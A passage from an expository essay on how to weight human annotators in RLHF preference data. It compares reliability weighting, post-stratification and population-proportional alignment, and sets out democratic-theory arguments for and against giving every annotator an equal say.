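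Real training would be less extreme, since people agree on many comparisons and the starting model already has preferences. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to trust incorrect labels. In their controlled tests, RE-PO's estimates were close to the true reliabilities, but they simulated unreliable annotators by adding random noise to copies of a dataset, which does not resemble a sincere minority. RE-PO also improved scores on AlpacaEval, but that benchmark uses a language model as its judge and does not measure whether the annotators' own preferences are represented.

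### Checking people against themselves

A developer can measure reliability without reference to the majority by asking people the same question twice. If someone chooses their preferred answer with probability $c$ each time, independently, their two answers match with probability

$$a = c^2 + (1-c)^2.$$

All six annotators have $c = 0.9$, so each would repeat their answer 82% of the time and none would lose weight. The check requires extra questions and works only if people don't remember their earlier answers. With ten repeated questions, the standard error of an 82% match rate is 12 percentage points, so a developer could easily mistake a careful annotator for a careless one.

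Consistency is also different from accuracy. People with mild opinions can look careless. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else by the word.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The dataset has no exact repeats, so they compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. When two prompts had equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

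The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing anyone from a panel will change some close verdicts by chance, but the gap in average ratings suggests that the filter also favored annotators who saw prompts as more harmful. Personal traits, including demographics and ideology, explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so the filter was not simply removing one social group.

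Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the rating scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In four of the seven pairs, the prompts also differed enough that one should have been rated more harmful, so a large difference between those ratings could reflect careful reading. A filter based on self-consistency is less likely to remove annotators who consistently hold a minority view than one based on agreement with other annotators, but it still changes whose opinions count.

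### Matching a population with known groups

Survey researchers routinely give people unequal weights to make a sample resemble a population. In *post-stratification*, they divide people into groups, such as age bands, and give each member of group $g$ the weight $P_g/q_g$, where $P_g$ is the group's share of the population and $q_g$ is its share of the sample, which here is the set of annotators.

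Surveys usually collect one set of answers per person. Preference data needs a correction for counts as well, so the weight on each comparison by annotator $i$ in group $g$ becomes

$$\frac{P_g}{q_g}\cdot\frac{1}{m_i}.$$

Suppose 80 younger annotators make 50 comparisons each and 20 older ones make 20 each, and older people are 35% of the population. The population weights are $0.65/0.80 = 0.81$ for each younger annotator and $0.35/0.20 = 1.75$ for each older one.

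| Weights on each comparison | Older people's share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| None (pooling) | 9% |
| Population weights only | 18% |
| Inverse-count weights only | 20% |
| Both | 35% |

Population weights alone leave older people with about half their proper share, because they correct for how few older people took part but not for how few comparisons each one supplied. A developer could instead divide $P_g$ by the group's share of the comparisons. This would give older people 35% of the total, but within each group the members who supplied the most comparisons would still have the most influence.

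With both corrections, each older annotator has a little more than twice the weight of a younger one. This violates anonymity among the annotators in order to represent the population equally. Whether that is legitimate depends on whom the annotators are supposed to represent. It also reduces precision somewhat, as the effective number of annotators falls from 100 under inverse-count weighting to 88.

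Weighting annotators by the population they represent becomes harder when developers use more characteristics. Four age bands, two sexes, five levels of education and five regions make 200 groups, so in a panel of 100, most groups would have one member or none. Survey researchers often adjust to the population totals for each characteristic separately, a method called *raking*, but no weight can represent a group with no members in the sample. For example, reweighting the select workers in Anthropic's survey could not have supplied the views of people over 55.

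Post-stratification also assumes that the people who took part resemble the rest of their group. This may not hold for Community Alignment, where many annotators over 55 struggled with the software. Those who managed to finish may be unusually comfortable with computers, and increasing their weight would not correct for that. Weighting also cannot recover a group's opinions on prompts that none of its members judged.

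### Inferring group sizes from pooled comparisons

Developers often do not know which groups their annotators belong to. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes *population-proportional alignment*, which needs no group labels. It defines a group as everyone with the same favorite response, and tries to make the language model give each response with a probability close to the share of people who favor it.

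Let $f_i$ be the fraction of people whose favorite is response $i$. These people choose it over every alternative, so its win share against any rival must be at least $f_i$. Its worst result therefore gives an upper limit on the group's size:

$$f_i \;\leq\; u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j).$$

The method gives response $i$ the probability $u_i / \sum_j u_j$. It satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: if some people rank a response higher and nothing else changes, its probability does not fall.
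- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one is at least as probable.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: every response has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability that its supporters' numbers call for. The value of $\alpha$ varies with the preferences but is always positive.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group that misreports its preferences cannot raise its favorite's probability above a limit that depends on the group's size. For this method the limit is $(1+f_i)/2$.

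Ordinary RLHF without a penalty violates the last two.

The limits $u_i$ do not determine the group sizes. For example, if A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each with two thirds of the votes, the population could be three equal groups with the rankings A–B–C, B–A–C and C–A–B. It could also be two thirds who rank the responses A–B–C and one third who rank them C–B–A, in which case nobody's favorite is B. The limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the method gives A half the probability and B and C a quarter each. In either population, every response gets at least 75% of its proportional share, which equals the guaranteed fraction $1/\sum_j u_j$. With $M$ responses, no method that uses only pairwise results can always guarantee a fraction above $2/M$.

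Some developers may prefer to favor the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other by majority. No method can always give it a probability of one and also satisfy proportional alignment, since supporters of the other responses would get nothing. The paper therefore adds a softmax parameter, written here as $\kappa$:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{u_i\,e^{\kappa u_i}}{\sum_j u_j\,e^{\kappa u_j}}.$$

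At $\kappa = 0$ this is the original method. As $\kappa$ grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the largest $u_i$, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner, and its probability rises from 50% at $\kappa = 0$ to 97% at $\kappa = 10$. In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, raising the parameter increased the policy's win rate against a random choice of film from 60% to 78%, but reduced the lowest ratio of a film's probability to its share of supporters from 0.49 to zero.

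#### What unequal activity does to the estimates

The theory assumes that win shares are averages over the population, and the experiments sampled comparisons to match. If some people supply more comparisons than others, the limits apply to shares of comparisons instead of shares of people. With only two responses, the method reproduces the pooled win share, so for the original six annotators it would give the blunt answer 58% of the time.

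With three responses, the method can also give a developer false assurance. Suppose one person from each of the three equal groups above supplies comparisons, and the one who favors C makes eight times as many on every pair as each of the others. The limits become 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C. The limit for A implies that at most 20% of people favor A, although a third do. The probabilities are 18%, 9% and 73%. From the pooled data, the developer would calculate that every response gets at least 91% of its proportional share, but B actually gets 27% of its share.

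A developer cannot detect this error from pooled comparisons, because a population in which 80% of people favor C would produce the same data. A developer who knows how many comparisons each person made can first calculate the win shares with each comparison weighted by the inverse of that person's count, which restores the original limits in this example. If people compared some pairs more often than others, the developer would have to equalize their weights on each pair separately.

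Careless answers cause a smaller error, because the limits assume that people never choose against their own ranking. If the six annotators are weighted equally, the gentle answer's win share is 77%, so the method would conclude that at most 77% of people support it, when the true figure is five out of six, or 83%.

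## Arguments over whether annotators should count equally

Reliability weights and population weights make some annotators count for more than others, and a developer can give a reason for either kind of weighting. The pooled likelihood also makes some annotators count for more, because they supplied more comparisons. Whether that is unfair depends on why an annotator's choices should affect the model.

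### The argument for equal weight

The argument has three premises:

1. The reward model settles disputes among people whose values differ.
2. No annotator has a greater claim than another to decide those disputes.
3. Working more hours does not create a greater claim.

Anyone who accepts all three should object when one person in six has 60% of the weight.

Some disagreements between annotators arise from mistakes or careless answers rather than different values. *Diverging Preferences* traced only a minority of the disagreements it sampled to errors in the responses, but people's own judgments can also be unstable, and equal weighting counts an unstable judgment as much as a settled one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) simulated panels of five annotators who voted on whether prompts were harmful. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent annotators changed the majority's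 verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed it on 11.

Other disputes don't need settling. Dai and Fleisig separate preferences that a developer can personalize from judgments that must affect every user. If some people want blunt answers and others want gentle ones, a chatbot can let each user choose, so neither group has to outvote the other. Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree, though they warn that systems with different goals could come into conflict. The first premise is most convincing for model behavior that is the same for all users, such as which requests the model refuses.

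Democratic theory supports the second premise. According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely consider equal weight for each person's opinion to be the defining feature of democracy, and Robert Dahl derived it from the "intrinsically equal worth" of all human beings. But equal worth gives equal claims to the people a decision affects, and most annotators take part because someone hired them. If a restaurant pays six strangers to taste its soup, their claims to decide what it serves are equal only because none of them has any. If the same is true of annotators, fairness to them does not require equal weights.

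The third premise is the hardest to deny. Wages already compensate people for their work, and a juror who sits through a longer trial does not get a second vote. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) defends unequal voting with the example of shareholders, who get more votes for owning more shares. But larger shareholders also have more to lose, whereas a contractor who makes 600 comparisons is no more affected by the finished model than one who makes 80. If the busier contractor is also more skilled, the skill might justify extra weight, and a developer could measure it directly.

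### Three roles for annotators

The second premise therefore needs an explanation of what annotators are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and chose labelers partly for agreeing with them. Designers who think an annotator got a comparison wrong have good reason to overrule the annotator. Treating annotators equally has no value in itself under this model. If one contractor reproduces the designers' judgment better than five others, it is sensible to give that person 60% of the weight. Spreading the weight more evenly may still serve as quality control by limiting the damage when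 someone misreads the instructions.

Annotators can instead supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Weight should depend on accuracy when the question is factual, and on how much new information each person adds when the aim is to learn community opinion. One person's hundredth answer adds little, so the best weights are often close to equal, but for statistical reasons. Coyne accepts that someone unusually good at judging what the community thinks could deserve extra weight. He also argues that people in different situations notice different harms, so a developer looking for evidence of harm needs a diverse pool more than a proportional one. That might justify giving a small group more weight than its size alone would.

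In the authority model, the annotators' choices give developers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". He finds it implausible that a lone annotator has such authority, but suggests that a group could have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and, probably, if the developers consent to be bound by them. Equal votes then matter in themselves, but only if the group is representative. A legislature that gave its members an extra vote for every hour in the chamber would misrepresent the country. A developer that removes annotators for disagreeing with its staff also destroys the independence their authority depends on.

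### A drug dose and an assisted death

Suppose a dataset contains two comparisons. In the first, a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and one response gives the correct figure while the other doubles it. In the second, a user asks whether it is wrong for a terminally ill person to seek an assisted death. One response defends the choice as permissible, and the other explains both sides without taking a position.

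| Role of annotators | Who should have weight on the dose | Who should have weight on assisted death |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Those who best match what the designers would say after checking a reference | Those who best match the designers' policy |
| Evidence | Those most likely to know the right dose | Whoever gives the most accurate picture of community opinion |
| Authority | Nobody, since no vote can make a dose safe | Members of a representative sample, equally |

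Equal votes could do harm on a question about a drug dose. Suppose one of six annotators is a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, and the others are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best weights are 2.94 for the pharmacist and 0.41 for each of the others, so the pharmacist's answer should prevail even when the other five all disagree. Pooling the comparisons gives the same result if the pharmacist supplied most of them, but if one of the others did, it gives most of the weight to someone who is right only 60% of the time.

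A survey might show that 60% of the public prefers the first of two responses about assisted death, but the developer would still have to decide whether to follow the majority. Coyne thinks the evidence model is unsuitable when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question. Developers can then use their own judgment or accept that of a representative group. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, which is a reason for it to use its own judgment, especially on style. When the model's answers could affect public debate, he favors binding input from the community.

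A comparison can have a right answer and still not fall under the evidence model. Coyne gives the example of whether a language model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The result is a fact, but he assigns the decision to the authority model because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

Pooling applies the same annotator weights to comparisons about drug doses and comparisons about assisted death. Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each kind of judgment, with its own annotators and instructions. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each pipeline should count in the finished model. The developer could spend less money by keeping one reward model, labeling every comparison by type, and weighting annotators by accuracy on drug doses and equally on assisted death.

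### A hired sample is not an electorate

Critics of equal weighting can argue that giving each annotator the same say may only make an arbitrary group look democratic. Nobody elected the annotators, and people who use the model or are affected by it may have had no chance to take part. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes alignment to aggregate preference as alignment to "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample".

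Equal weighting can make a pool less representative. Suppose people over 55 are 30% of the population but only 10% of the annotators, and each makes nearly four times as many comparisons as a younger annotator. Older annotators then supply 30% of the comparisons, so pooling all comparisons happens to match their share of the population, while equal weighting cuts their share to 10%.

The remedy is to correct for both problems, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) does. The method uses each person's probability of being chosen for a representative panel by lottery, or sortition. One version trains only on comparisons from the people selected, and another keeps everyone and weights them by their probability of selection. Both first apply inverse-count weighting, which the paper describes as "one person, one voice". In the example, each older annotator would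 need nearly four times the weight of a younger one. Pooling produced the same ratio, but this one would not change if older annotators worked fewer hours, and the busiest of them would not count for more than the others.

This answers the objection only if the developer knows which population the panel should represent. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system affects and suggest that these people might elect representatives or delegate their right to give feedback, as in *liquid democracy*. Someone who gave feedback for nine other people as well as themselves would have ten times the usual weight, so that everyone represented counted equally. An annotator who makes ten times as many comparisons gets the same extra weight without anyone having agreed to it.

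### People with more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey challenge equal votes on philosophical grounds, holding that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They accept equal votes in national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. They argue that equal power is disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because it lets people who hardly care overrule people whose lives the decision will change.

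They support this with a theorem. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well option $x$ serves person $i$'s interests, and let $f$ be a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. In a choice between $x$ and $y$, person $i$'s vote has the weight

$$w_i(x,y) = \big|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))\big|.$$

If everyone votes for their own interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger total $\sum_i f(I_i)$, because the winning side's weights add up to what its members gain and the losing side's weights add up to what its members lose. In Aouad and colleagues' example, 70% of people prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% oppose it by 10. A hundred people with equal votes would pass it, but if votes are weighted by stakes, with no extra priority for the badly off, it loses by 300 to 70.

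Applied to chatbots, this seems to support pooling. Someone who uses a chatbot all day probably has more at stake than someone who opens it once a month, and also has more opportunities to give feedback, so the number of comparisons a person supplies might roughly measure their stake.

The number of comparisons a person supplies is a very rough measure of how much they have at stake. A person who asks a single question about a suspected overdose has more at stake in the answer than someone who generates fifty advertising slogans a day. Weights based on stakes also have to change from one pair of options to the next, whereas a high count raises a person's influence on anything the reward model generalizes to. Some people with a great deal at stake never use the product, such as job applicants whose letters an employer screens with it. For hired annotators, the number of comparisons doesn't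 indicate stakes at all. The principle that people with more at stake should have more influence does support giving blind users more weight on how a model describes images, but a developer can do that without also giving more weight to people who supply more comparisons.

Heavy users may also be the ones who can afford a subscription. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend weighting votes by how much each decision affects a person, and they address the worry that the rich would gain votes through their property. They reply that wealth need not mean strong interests, and that poor people may have more at stake in a site important to their way of life than a billionaire has in an investment there. This reply depends on measuring interests, whereas weighting by feedback counts would give more influence to people who pay for access, whatever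 their interests.

Angell and Huseby also discuss a rival proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that closely resembles inverse-count weighting. Each person gets one vote in total and divides it among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that equal totals have no value in themselves, because the purpose of a vote is to give people some control over decisions that affect their lives. Annotators have less control than Goodin and Tanasoca's voters, who choose how to divide their own votes. If the developer assigns an annotator 90 poems and 10 medical questions, that person has only a tenth of a vote on medicine, even if they care only about medicine.

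### Extra votes for better judgment

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that everybody should have a voice, but not necessarily an equal one. When two people with a joint interest disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it a greater injustice for the person with better judgment to yield to the person with worse judgment. He proposed extra votes for people with more education or more demanding occupations. A developer who gives more weight to annotators with degrees or high test scores follows similar reasoning.

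Even Mill's defense of unequal votes does not support weighting annotators by volume, because he attached conditions to the extra votes. They could not depend on wealth, because accident has too much to do with who gets rich. An occupation counted only if someone had performed it successfully for perhaps three years. Voluntary examinations had to be open to everyone, however poor. And the people with extra votes must never outweigh the rest of the community combined. The prolific annotator in the six-person example fails this last condition by holding 60% of the weight, and has demonstrated only a willingness to keep working.

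Weights based on real competence require a different reply. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that expertise helps people judge whether a policy will achieve its aim, but gives them no right to represent other people's interests. They make an exception when everyone has the same interests and only their information differs, which covers the drug dose example. When interests conflict, they want experts to have influence by persuading others before the vote.

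Annotators usually work alone, so an expert has nobody to persuade. A developer could make up for this by showing annotators an expert's explanation before they choose, while still counting each annotator once. Another of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposals, which suits annotation better, is to set a minimum standard of competence that the public can accept and treat everyone above it equally. For preference data, annotators might meet the standard by showing that they have read both responses, rather than by agreeing with the majority.

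None of this proves that equal weights produce better models. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that anyone who defends democratic alignment by its results must show that it would make people better off, and must seriously consider rule by the competent as an alternative. For annotator weights, this would require an experiment that trains models with equal and unequal weights and measures how each model affects people's well-being.

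### Minorities under equal weights

Equal weighting can make the same people lose every time. If five annotators want gentle answers and a sixth wants blunt ones, inverse-count weighting makes the gentle answer win on every question. Pooling the comparisons protected the sixth annotator, though only because that person supplied so many. If prolific annotators belong to a group that the majority has long ignored, equal weighting could silence them. Coyne notes that people may have reason to accept majority rule when many separate issues give them other chances to win, but a permanent minority has no such chances. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* points out that majorities have also endorsed discriminatory norms, so a fair procedure does not guarantee a decent result.

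The strength of this objection depends on what equal weighting is supposed to do. It stops a small group from winning through volume, but it was never a guarantee against majorities. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer can add one. They look for the model with the highest total welfare among those that leave nobody below a chosen floor. If person $n$ starts with weight $w_n$, the solution also maximizes a weighted total in which that person's weight is

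$$w_n + \eta_n, \qquad \eta_n \geq 0.$$

The extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero for everyone whose welfare ends up above the floor. Only people whose welfare would otherwise fall below the floor can receive extra weight.

Protecting minorities in this way gives people unequal weights, but it need not violate anonymity. If everyone starts with the same weight and has the same floor, two people who swap preferences also swap any extra weight. The extra weight therefore depends on people's preferences, whereas pooling gives more weight to whoever supplies the most comparisons.

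The developer needs a model of each person's preferences to apply the floor. A floor equal to the welfare from a coin flip is always achievable, because the developer could choose by coin flip, but a higher floor may not be. On Community Alignment, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that raising the floor reduced average welfare, because protecting a small number of people greatly lowered everyone else's welfare. Some of those people might want things that nobody should protect. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable principle excludes offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Someone would have to decide which annotators' preferences count as offensive.

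### Who should set the weights

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights concentrate power in whoever sets them, but add that pooled RLHF already sets weights implicitly. Developers who leave the data as it is have in practice left the weights to their recruiters, pay rates and vendors, and once they know this, keeping those weights is also a choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat who should make that choice as a question of governance and do not try to answer it.

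Developers are the obvious candidates to set the weights because they hold the records and are responsible for what the model does. Coyne thinks it may be desirable to keep responsibility with them, since a company that defers to annotators has some grounds for saying that a harmful output was not its decision. But a developer could try several sets of weights and keep the one that produces the model it already wanted.

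*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public should have a role in an AI system's objectives and design choices, as well as in supplying data. Annotator weights are one of those choices. A citizens' assembly that set them would also have to decide how to weight its own members' votes. One vote each is a natural starting point, because the members would not yet have agreed on any reason for unequal votes. Following Coyne's division, the assembly could set the weighting rule only for contested moral and political comparisons and leave style and factual accuracy to the developer.

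Whoever sets the weighting rule should do so before collection begins, so that the weights cannot depend on what annotators report. Publishing the rule in advance would make it harder for a developer to adjust the weights after seeing the results.

Outsiders can judge the choice only if they know about it. Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for public descriptions of RLHF that do not match the pipeline. A company might advertise that the public shaped its model while selecting annotators who agreed with its staff, and so appear to share responsibility for decisions it had kept for itself. The InstructGPT researchers avoided this by stating that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A useful disclosure would cover:

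- the role annotators played for each kind of comparison;
- how the developer recruited and paid them, and whom it removed and why;
- the effective number of annotators on each major topic;
- the rule for weighting them, and when the developer adopted it;
- how much the reward model changes when each annotator counts equally.

A developer could report all of these items without naming an annotator or releasing a comparison. The last is probably the most informative, because concentration does little harm when busy and occasional annotators have the same preferences. It could be reported as the percentage of test pairs that the pooled and equally weighted reward models rank differently, with separate figures for factual and contested questions.
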